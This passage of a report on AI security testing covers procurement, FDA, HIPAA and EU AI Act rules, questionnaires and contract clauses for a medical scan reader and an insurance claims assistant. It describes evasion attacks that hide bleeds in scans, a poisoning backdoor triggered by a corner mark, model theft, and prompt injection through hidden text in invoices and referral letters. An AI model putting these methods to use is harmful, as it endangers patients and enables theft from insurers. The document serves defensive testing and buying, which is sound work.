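FDA also recommends that manufacturers describe how their devices would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once. Unlike an altered scan, which endangers one patient, an altered model file could endanger patients at every hospital that installs it. Testers should therefore spend part of their time on the server that sends out updates.

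The guidance is weaker on retrained models. FDA says algorithm changes are unlikely to affect cybersecurity if they leave the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone, and it suggests a shorter submission for them. That is sensible for a corrected formula, but retraining can change which altered scans fool a model even when the rest of the software stays the same. The manufacturer should repeat its test attacks on the retrained model whatever the submission requires.

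### The draft on AI-enabled devices

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals with attacks on models more directly, but it is still a draft. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reported on October 2 that FDA had made finishing the draft a top priority for fiscal year 2027. The previous year, it was on FDA's B-list of lower-priority documents. A hospital can ask a manufacturer to follow the draft but shouldn't describe it as an FDA requirement.

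The draft names seven risks that attackers could create or worsen. Three of them are attacks that a tester could try on the scan reader:

| Attack | What it could mean for the scan reader | Controls that FDA suggests | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds training scans with a tiny corner mark and the label "no bleed", so the model learns to pass any scan with that mark | Validate and clean the data, look for anomalies, check that files haven't changed | A file can be unchanged and still have had a false label from the start |
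| Evasion | Small changes to a scan hide a bleed from the model | Train the model on such attacks, check inputs strictly | An altered scan can be a valid file that passes every check |
| Model theft | A criminal sends many scans, records the answers and trains a copy | Control access, hide a watermark in the model to prove ownership | A watermark doesn't stop the thief from practising evasion on the copy |

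The other four risks are data leakage, overfitting (fitting the training data too closely), bias and a gradual decline in performance. Prompt injection isn't on the list, though FDA doesn't present the list as complete. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points to a longer list, AAMI CR515:2025, which sets out 15 types of threat to medical devices that use machine learning.

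In its draft guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to explain how their security tests address the risks to the model. The tests should include at least penetration testing and fuzz testing, which checks whether malformed input makes the software fail. A manufacturer could do both without testing for evasion. Fuzz testing might use a scan with half its data missing, whereas an evasion attack uses a scan that looks normal. A reviewer could reasonably reject an explanation that covered only the two minimum tests, but FDA would make the draft clearer by asking for an evasion test by name.

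### Attacking the scan reader

Suppose the testers collect 400 scans, each from a different patient with a confirmed bleed. The reader flags 380 of them, or 95%. Only those 380 count as targets, because the reader has already missed the other 20.

The testers use a copy of the model to calculate changes to the scan of at most two brightness levels out of 256, which a radiologist would be unlikely to notice. An attack succeeds if the model no longer flags the scan.

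| Change to the 380 scans | Bleeds the reader now misses | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes of the same size | 4 | 1% |
| Calculated changes, given straight to the model | 228 | 60% |
| The same altered scans, sent through the whole product | 57 | 15% |
| Changes recalculated to survive the product's processing | 171 | 45% |

The random changes are a control showing that the model tolerates ordinary noise, so the missed bleeds in the other rows are mostly due to the attack. The rate falls to 15% in the whole product because the software resizes each scan before the model reads it, which blurs tiny changes. But an attacker who knows about the resizing can allow for it, so 45% is the better estimate.

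These figures are easier to interpret than those for the claims assistant. The scan reader always returns the same output for the same file, so one run per scan is enough. The scans also come from different patients, so the results are closer to independent. The 95% Wilson interval for the last row is about 40% to 50%.

An attacker also needs a way to alter the scans. A penetration tester might plug a laptop into an unused network socket in the radiology department, find that scans travel unencrypted and replace one on its way to the reader. If she couldn't, the model would still have the weakness, but it would be harder to exploit. A conventional test might stop once she had replaced the scan with a blank image, and the hospital wouldn't learn that she could have hidden a bleed from the reader without anyone noticing.

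The cheapest fix is for the scanner to sign each file digitally and for the reader to reject any file that has changed since. This doesn't cover scans that patients bring from other clinics on a disc. The manufacturer could also train the model on altered scans, which might cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 10%. But if the retrained model flags only 368 of the 400 unaltered scans, it would miss 12 more real bleeds per 400 than before, even with no attacker involved.

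FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they manage this trade-off. Here the manufacturer could reasonably choose the signature and keep the more accurate model, because the radiologist still reads every scan and a successful attack would delay the diagnosis, not prevent it. A product that decided by itself which scans a doctor sees should need much stronger protection.

### Devices that use generative AI

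FDA offers less guidance to manufacturers that put a language model in a device. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked for comments by October 19. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces the paper, FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor.

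The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices mentions prompt injection. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten proposed areas of testing, one of which covers adversarial prompts and attempts to push the device outside its intended role. A device that refuses too many proper requests would also do badly. The tests would apply to the finished device, not the model alone. Another area calls for repeated runs and reworded prompts. Any language model used to judge the answers would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the company that developed the device's model.

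FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The argument is good for gradual decline in performance but weaker for attacks, because clinicians who review a sample of 500 outputs a month will probably see none of the few that an attacker has altered.

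Another idea is for model developers to voluntarily give FDA a confidential file describing their training data, safeguards and commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Having a file wouldn't mean FDA had approved the model for any use, so each manufacturer would still have to test its own device.

### The proposed HIPAA rule

FDA's rules apply to manufacturers. Hospitals and health insurers have duties under the Security Rule of HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy. The rule also covers their "business associates", the companies that handle patients' records for them. If a health insurer bought the claims assistant, the vendor would normally be a business associate.

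The existing HIPAA Security Rule requires a risk analysis and periodic security evaluations, but it doesn't specify penetration tests. In January 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a proposal that would require vulnerability scans at least every six months and penetration tests at least every 12 months. Business associates would also have to confirm their safeguards in writing every year.

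Hospital groups objected to the cost and asked HHS to withdraw the proposal. HHS's regulatory agenda had given May 2026 as the target for a final rule, but the six-month and 12-month intervals become binding only once a final rule containing them is published in the Federal Register and its compliance date arrives.

Even if adopted as proposed, the rule wouldn't require anyone to attack a model. A tester could meet the yearly requirement by breaking into the hospital's network without altering any scans. But the hospital could use the yearly test as an occasion to try altering scans too.

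### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

EU law is more explicit about attacks on models. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

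The altered scan is a clear example of an input designed to cause a model to make a mistake. A hidden instruction in an invoice probably counts too, although the article doesn't use the term "prompt injection".

Article 15 specifies the result but doesn't prescribe a penetration test. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before sale, against measures chosen in advance. Together, they give a manufacturer good reason to run an evasion test like the one on the 380 scans, and to decide beforehand what success rate it would accept.

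A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if an outside body must assess it under the EU's device rules, as is usual for software that helps with diagnosis. The Act also lists high-risk uses outside regulated products, including deciding who qualifies for public assistance, so a European disaster agency's version of the claims assistant would probably be high-risk. The list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not ordinary claims for damaged property.

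The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, entered into force in July and postponed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15, for the high-risk uses on the Act's list | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
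| Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |

The date for medical devices also depends on a December 2025 European Commission proposal to move them to a part of the Act where Article 15 wouldn't apply to them directly. Manufacturers should check the status of that proposal before planning for 2028. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires device software to meet the state of the art in information security.

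### Article 55 and the provider's own tests

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by running and documenting adversarial tests. It must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering.

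Suppose the scan reader's manufacturer adds a feature that uses such a model to draft the radiologist's report from the scan results and the referral letter. The manufacturer can reasonably rely on the model's provider for evidence about dangers in the model itself, such as whether it helps people make biological weapons. Article 53 also entitles the manufacturer to information about the model's capabilities and limitations, so that it can meet its own duties.

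A company that builds a product on another provider's AI model can't use that provider's tests as proof that its own product is secure, because a model could pass every test for systemic risk and still write "no bleeding" because of hidden text in a referral letter.

A company that builds on an AI model may not see the provider's adversarial tests. The EU AI Act requires the provider to keep a detailed description of them, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. The information that Article 53 requires the provider to give companies building on the model doesn't have to include that description.

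### The missing standard

The AI Act leaves most of the technical detail to European standards. A product that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers. The presumption begins only when the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 ("pr" marks a draft). Their work on AI standards fell well behind schedule, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing later dates. If a supplier claims to meet "the AI Act's cybersecurity standard", the hospital should ask for the Official Journal reference. A supplier without one can still follow the draft, but it has to prove compliance with its own evidence.

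### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. Manufacturers must apply "effective and regular tests and reviews" to the security of their products. The Act doesn't set a testing interval or name attacks on AI. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on September 11, 2026, and the testing duty begins on December 11, 2027.

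The scan reader is exempt because the Act excludes products under the Medical Device Regulation. The claims assistant's status is less clear. The Act generally doesn't cover software offered only as an online service, but it does cover remote processing that a product needs in order to work. If the vendor sold an app for claimants' phones, the Act could cover the servers behind the app.

Some high-risk AI products fall under both the EU AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. For these, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer must still show separately that the model is accurate and robust.

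### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code is voluntary, though many of its provisions use the word "shall". Under the code, developers are to test the security of every model and system before release, and organisations that deploy a system are to test it again with the developers' help. The code also recommends that testers be independent and have skills relevant to AI, and that developers share their findings with the deploying organisations.

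ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both are voluntary. A manufacturer that follows EN 304 223 gets no presumption of compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act, because it is not a harmonised standard under the Act. That harmonised standard is still missing, and EN 304 223 is easy to mistake for it because it is a European standard on AI security.

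## How buyers turn this into questions, contract terms and deliverables

Few of these laws and standards specify which attacks a buyer should ask about, so the buyer's own paperwork matters a lot. When the insurer first shows interest in the claims assistant, its purchasing department will probably send the vendor a standard questionnaire, and the person who sends it may never have heard of prompt injection.

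### The questionnaire

One of the newest forms is the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud services. For each control in the alliance's AI catalogue, the supplier answers a question about itself, such as "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and has space to give reasons and evidence.

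The controls are more informative than that sample question. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) explain what each control means for a company that, like the vendor, builds on an AI model. HITRUST, which certifies security mainly in US health care, has drafted a similar requirement that a hospital might apply to the same vendor.

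| Item | An answer that would be true but weak | What the buyer should ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic penetration tests by independent third parties (Cloud Security Alliance, TVM-07) | "Yes", after a test of the login page | Did the testers upload documents with hidden instructions? |
| Independent assessment at least yearly, with adversarial testing "where applicable" (A&A-02) | "Yes", after an audit of written policies | Who decided that adversarial testing didn't apply, and why? |
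| A new assessment after significant changes, such as a new model (A&A-03) | "Yes", because a policy calls for one | When were the last three model changes, and which tests followed them? |
| Security tests after a repair, for example for prompt injection (TVM-11) | "Yes", after one failed attempt | How many attempts did the testers make before and after? |
| AI red teaming or penetration testing that considers AI-specific threats, yearly and before new models go live (HITRUST draft) | "Yes", after a check for poisoned training data | Which attacks did the team try on the whole product? |

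The vendor could give all these weak answers honestly. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance on TVM-07 deals mostly with ranking vulnerabilities by impact and doesn't mention prompt injection, which comes up under other controls. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists, so an ordinary penetration test is enough. A buyer who quotes a control number should also give the edition, because penetration testing is TVM-07 now but was TVM-06 in version 1.0.3, according to Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*.

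Banks and insurers often use the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) from Shared Assessments, an industry group concerned with supplier risk. GLACIS, which publishes its own questionnaire template, reports that the 2024 edition had more than 600 questions in 21 risk categories and added a section on AI that draws on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. stateofai.pages.dev's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* says the 2026 edition maps to ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, and mentions a three-tier vendor evaluation from FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing threat information. These are secondary accounts, so the forms themselves are a more reliable guide for vendors. Neither NIST's framework nor ISO 42001 sets a pass mark for resisting attacks, so the insurer will probably learn more from a completed SIG about the vendor's policies than about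 what happened when someone uploaded a malicious invoice.

Universities use EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT). The vendor might receive it if a university wanted the assistant for its student health plan. EDUCAUSE Review's *HECVAT 4* (2025) announced new and updated AI questions, and SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* calls the AI section the edition's most significant addition. The form starts with a page that filters out sections irrelevant to the product. A vendor that doesn't describe its product as AI might never see the AI questions, so the buyer should check that page first.

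SANS, a security training company, publishes a self-assessment that grades organisations from 0 to 5. An organisation reaches 3 on AI purchasing if it requires adversarial test results before purchase. An organisation that can't point to a document should give itself no more than 2. The insurer could sensibly apply the same rule to the vendor's answers and treat any "yes" without an attached document as unproven.

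### Choosing the testers

The insurer decides to pay for a test because of the vendor's answers, and two firms bid. One promises complete coverage in a day using a library of 5,000 jailbreaks, and says it will provide a safety score out of 100. The other offers ten days of work on invoices and case summaries, with a log of every attempt.

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, published in February 2026, should help the insurer choose between them. The criteria cover tests for both security failures and harmful or false output. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the warning signs include claims of complete coverage, stock jailbreaks passed off as original work, scores that nobody can reproduce, and tests that look only at what the model writes. The cheaper bid has at least the first of these and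 possibly all four. The criteria suggest questions that the insurer could put to both firms:

- Can you show us a redacted finding that your own custom testing produced?
- How would you test an attack that starts in one session and finishes in another?
- Do you check what the tools did as well as what the model wrote?
- Who confirms a serious finding by hand?
- Could our engineers replay a successful attack from your logs?
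- How long do you keep our data, and does any outside model provider receive it?

The question about sessions is a good test of skill, because the planted note worked only when a claimant came back the next day.

usd's *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026) criticises the guide from a testing firm's point of view. The firm points out that German buyers would call most of these services penetration tests. It also objects that the guide gives automated tools too much prominence, and that its division into "simple" and "advanced" systems is too crude, since even a basic chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. Its most important complaint is that the guide neglects the web pages, permissions and servers around the model. usd sells tests of exactly those things, but the faulty bank-details page supports its point. The insurer should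 add a question about the ordinary software to its list.

The buyer should also see each bidder's threat model before comparing prices. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a team hired to test a bank. Lockpicks help the team test the building, but they may make staff suspicious and spoil an attempt to talk its way in. If the tools don't suit what the bank most wants to protect, the test can leave it with a false sense of security. An insurer worried about theft could be misled in the same way if it hired a team equipped mainly to produce offensive text.

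### Terms to negotiate

The contract decides whether the insurer gets this evidence only once or for as long as it uses the product.

| Term | What the insurer wants | What the vendor wants | A workable compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | A full test every six months | One test a year, when it suits the vendor | One full test a year on an agreed date |
| Retest triggers | Any change | None | A new model version, system prompt, tool or data source |
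| Independence | A firm that the insurer picks | Its own staff or its usual firm | An outside firm that both accept, which reports to both at once |
| Report | The full report | A one-page summary letter | Full results, without working attack text until the vendor has repaired the flaw |
| Repair times | A fixed deadline for every finding | "Reasonable efforts" | A short deadline for containing the problem and a longer one for repairing it |
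| Buyer's right to test | At any time, on the live product | No such right | Once a year on a copy, with notice and signed rules of engagement |
| Subcontractors' evidence | The model provider's own test reports | Whatever the provider publishes | The provider's available evidence, plus tests of the product with that model |
| Confidentiality | Freedom to share findings | Complete secrecy | Sharing with supervisors and auditors, and warnings to other affected customers |

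A vendor couldn't comply with a trigger that covers "any change". The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, made this objection to GSA's June draft. The draft's definition of a material change included any modification that "could affect" trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. The association said that people may update a system's components several times a day, and that automated tools may alter them several times an hour. It wanted a standard based on risk. A short list of changes, such as adding a tool, is easier to apply because an engineer can tell at once whether she has made one of them.

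The dispute over the report is harder to settle because both sides have a good case. An insurer can't learn from a summary letter that mentions "no outstanding critical findings" what attacks were attempted, which versions were tested or what was left out. But a full report contains instructions for stealing from every customer who uses the assistant, and the vendor can't control how ten customers store it. Under the compromise in the table, the vendor withholds only the wording of attacks that still work. If the insurer has to accept a letter, the testing firm should write and sign it.

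Repair deadlines need to reflect who can make the repair. The vendor can promise to switch off reissued payments within a day and correct its own code within two weeks, but it can't promise when the model provider will retrain a model. The vendor will also want time to fix problems before the insurer can cancel. The association complained that GSA's draft set no minimum period between a notice of non-compliance with the bias principles and termination, and warned that contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk.

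The insurer can also test only what the provider allows, so the contract should require the vendor to ask for permission. Secrecy terms must not prevent other customers from learning about a dangerous flaw. For example, a missing permission check that the insurer's testers find in the shared search index would also put the federal agency's files at risk. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines call for suppliers to notify anyone downstream whose systems a vulnerability affects.

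### A bad clause and a better one

The insurer's lawyer might begin with one sentence: "The system shall be secure against prompt injection."

No vendor can truthfully accept this clause. It doesn't define an attack, a consequence or a rate, so the vendor is in breach if a single hidden instruction ever works, even if it only adds a silly word to a summary. No test could show compliance either, since 300 failed attacks in a row would still be consistent with a success rate near 1%. The weakness is also in the model, which the vendor can't repair. The clause would therefore favour careless vendors who sign without reading closely over honest ones who refuse.

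The lawyer may want the promise, realistic or not, so that the vendor pays if a thief succeeds. That is a reasonable aim, but an indemnity for unauthorised payments would achieve it more directly, and the vendor could cap or insure it. The testing clause would then only need to cover how the product is tested.

Here is an illustration, which a lawyer would need to adapt:

> (a) The Supplier shall use code outside the model to stop the Product from paying any account that the claimant has not confirmed through the Customer's identity check, or paying any invoice twice.
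>
> (b) At least once every 12 months, an independent tester acceptable to both parties shall try to make the Product send an unauthorised payment or disclose another person's file. The tester shall make at least 300 varied attempts at each goal and cover every route by which outside text reaches the model.
>
> (c) The Supplier shall rerun its stored attacks before it introduces a new model version, system prompt, tool or data source, and within two working days of detecting that anyone else has made such a change.
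>
> (d) The Customer shall receive the configuration, the attempts and successes for each attack, and a list of what the tester left out.
>
> (e) If an attack reaches either goal, the Supplier shall disable the affected function within one working day and restore it only after a successful retest.
>
> (f) The Supplier does not promise that the model will resist every attack.

Paragraph (a) is an absolute promise, but the vendor can keep it because it depends entirely on ordinary code. If the vendor won't sign even that, the insurer should ask what else protects its money if the model is fooled. The detection rule in (c) deals with silent updates, but works only if the vendor logs model versions.

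### The evidence pack and renewal

The documents that the vendor hands over should let an outsider judge the test without having been there. An adequate pack for the claims assistant would contain:

- the threat model, the agreed goals and the rules of engagement
- a diagram of the product, with the exact model version, system prompt version, tools, permissions, filters and data sources, and any difference from the live product
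- the testers' names, employer, relevant experience, level of access and days worked
- the published lists and tools they used, with versions, and the time they spent on attacks designed for this product
- attempts and successes for each attack, how the testers judged success, and the error rate of any automated judge
- each finding, with steps to reproduce it, its consequence, its severity and its owner
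- results from before and after each repair, including tests on legitimate invoices
- a coverage statement
- the model provider's written permission and whatever evidence it supplies about its own systems
- a log of changes since the test, with the regression results for each

Several of these items follow OWASP's advice on testing. The change log is the most likely to be missing, because it becomes important after the testers have finished.

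It is also the most useful document at renewal. Before signing for another year, the insurer can use it to check whether every new model version has a matching test and whether old findings have come back. The insurer should compare success rates only if the testers used the same attacks and scoring both times. If the vendor last tested in March and added a tool in August that changes customers' addresses, the insurer has a specific reason to delay signing, and it has more bargaining power before it signs than it will have during the next 12 months.

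### Overstating results to the US government

A vendor that exaggerates its test results to the insurer risks a contract dispute, and one that exaggerates to the disaster-relief agency also risks liability under the False Claims Act. The Act lets the US government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or makes a false statement that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a sales director who signs a statement without opening the report may be liable. An employee who knows about the deception can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

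A legal commentary on Mondaq warns defence contractors that ordinary sales exaggeration can become the basis of such a case when it appears in a proposal or progress report. The risks it lists include overstating a model's accuracy, failing to disclose known limitations, and implying that a model has been validated in a setting where it hasn't. The commentary describes enforcement over AI as active and expanding but names no cases, so it doesn't show how many prosecutions there have been.

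These risks correspond closely to the ways in which a test report can mislead:

| Statement in the proposal | What actually happened | A statement the vendor could defend |
|---|---|---|
| "Independently red-teamed" | The vendor's own staff ran the test | "Our internal security team tested the product in March" |
| "No successful prompt injections" | Nobody tested uploaded documents | "No successes in 300 attempts through the chat window; we did not test uploads" |
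| "Tested in its production configuration" | The provider has replaced the model since | "Tested on 20 March with the previous model; regression results for the current one attached" |

Liability for a false claim requires more than an honest mistake, and the false statement must be capable of influencing payment. The agency can make that influence much clearer by making the test report a condition of payment. A clause promising security against prompt injection is also more dangerous here. A product that later fails doesn't automatically make the vendor's invoice a false claim, but a vendor that signed that promise while holding a report of successful attacks would have trouble arguing that it didn't know the promise was false.

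### The cost to small suppliers

Two testers working for three weeks provide 30 days of work, which costs $60,000 at an assumed $2,000 a day. That is 2% of a contract worth $3 million a year but 40% of one worth $150,000 a year. If six customers with $150,000 contracts accept the same report, the test costs about 7% of their combined annual payments.

The paperwork also adds to a supplier's costs. Each questionnaire takes 20 to 40 hours to complete by hand, and the process adds four to eight weeks to a sale, according to estimates from stateofai.pages.dev. The figures are rough, but they imply that questionnaires from ten prospective customers would take 200 to 400 hours, or five to ten weeks of one employee's time.

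In comments summarised by PSC (2026), the Professional Services Council asked GSA for a phased timetable and warned that its clause would burden small businesses disproportionately. The Association for Competitive Technology added that small companies often lack the legal departments to interpret vague requirements. Both groups represent contractors, and they objected to the whole clause rather than to the price of red-teaming specifically. But if only large vendors can afford to bid, the agency has less choice and may not get a safer product. A buyer can reduce the cost by accepting a recent shared evidence pack and paying only for tests of its own data sources and payment tools.

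### How expectations will probably develop

Over the next few years, buyers will probably expect vendors to test against published lists of attacks and will incorporate those lists into contracts by reference. They might add "including the current OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications" to a vendor's existing duty to commission "an annual penetration test".

Buyers tend to extend the documents they already have to cover AI. The Cloud Security Alliance based its AI questionnaire on its cloud questionnaire, SIG and HECVAT gained AI sections, and HITRUST's draft puts AI red teaming and penetration testing in the same yearly requirement. These examples are good evidence about forms but weaker evidence about signed contracts, which are mostly private and may be changing more slowly.

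The rules leave room for such lists because they specify outcomes more often than methods. Article 15 of the EU AI Act calls for resistance to attack, and DORA calls for "appropriate" tests. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compared its 247 controls with other documents, it found full counterparts for only 50 in the AI Act and 18 in NIST's AI risk framework and its generative AI companion. It says such documents deliberately omit implementation controls. There are exceptions, such as the 2026 defence act, in which Congress named prompt injection and six other threats, but naming a threat doesn't specify which attacks a tester should try.

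Assessors need something more specific. Otherwise, two competent assessors could examine the claims assistant and disagree about whether the vendor had done enough, and the vendor couldn't prepare for either assessment. Suppliers also have an interest in this. The Association for Competitive Technology asked GSA to describe objective benchmarks when signing a contract, although its request concerned bias tests.

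The lists are also becoming easier for assessors to use. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) argues that the accompanying assessment and audit material matters more than the new controls. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* connects the threats in ATLAS to security controls and includes interview questions for assessors. According to the programme of ICCC, a conference on product security certification, an international group is drafting ISO/IEC 25959, on "attack potential" for deep-learning technology. Attack potential is roughly the skill, time and equipment that an attack needs. A standard way to rate it could make up for a serious weakness in today's lists, which don't measure how hard a testing team tried.

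Some evidence points the other way. GSA narrowed its clause before issuing it, and the published summaries don't mention a list of attacks. CMMC is under review, so the most obvious route for AI checks on defence contractors is uncertain. Small suppliers will resist new testing costs. The lists also differ so much that citing one may not satisfy a buyer who prefers another. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, fully matches only 70 of the Cloud Security Alliance's 247 controls and has no equivalent for 104.

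The setbacks at GSA and in CMMC weaken the forecast mainly for federal contracts, because banks and hospitals can change a form without waiting for a new rule. Cost could help or hurt the forecast, because one test against a list that ten customers accept is cheaper than ten different tests. The forecast therefore seems more likely than not for regulated private buyers by the end of 2028, and closer to an even chance for federal agencies. It would be wrong if most large buyers still asked only for an annual penetration test by then, or if regulators had begun to prescribe which attacks to run.

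A contract clause that refers to a published list should also reserve some of the testers' time for attacks tailored to the product. A team could test every entry on the list without trying the combination of flaws that allowed the planted note to cause a theft.
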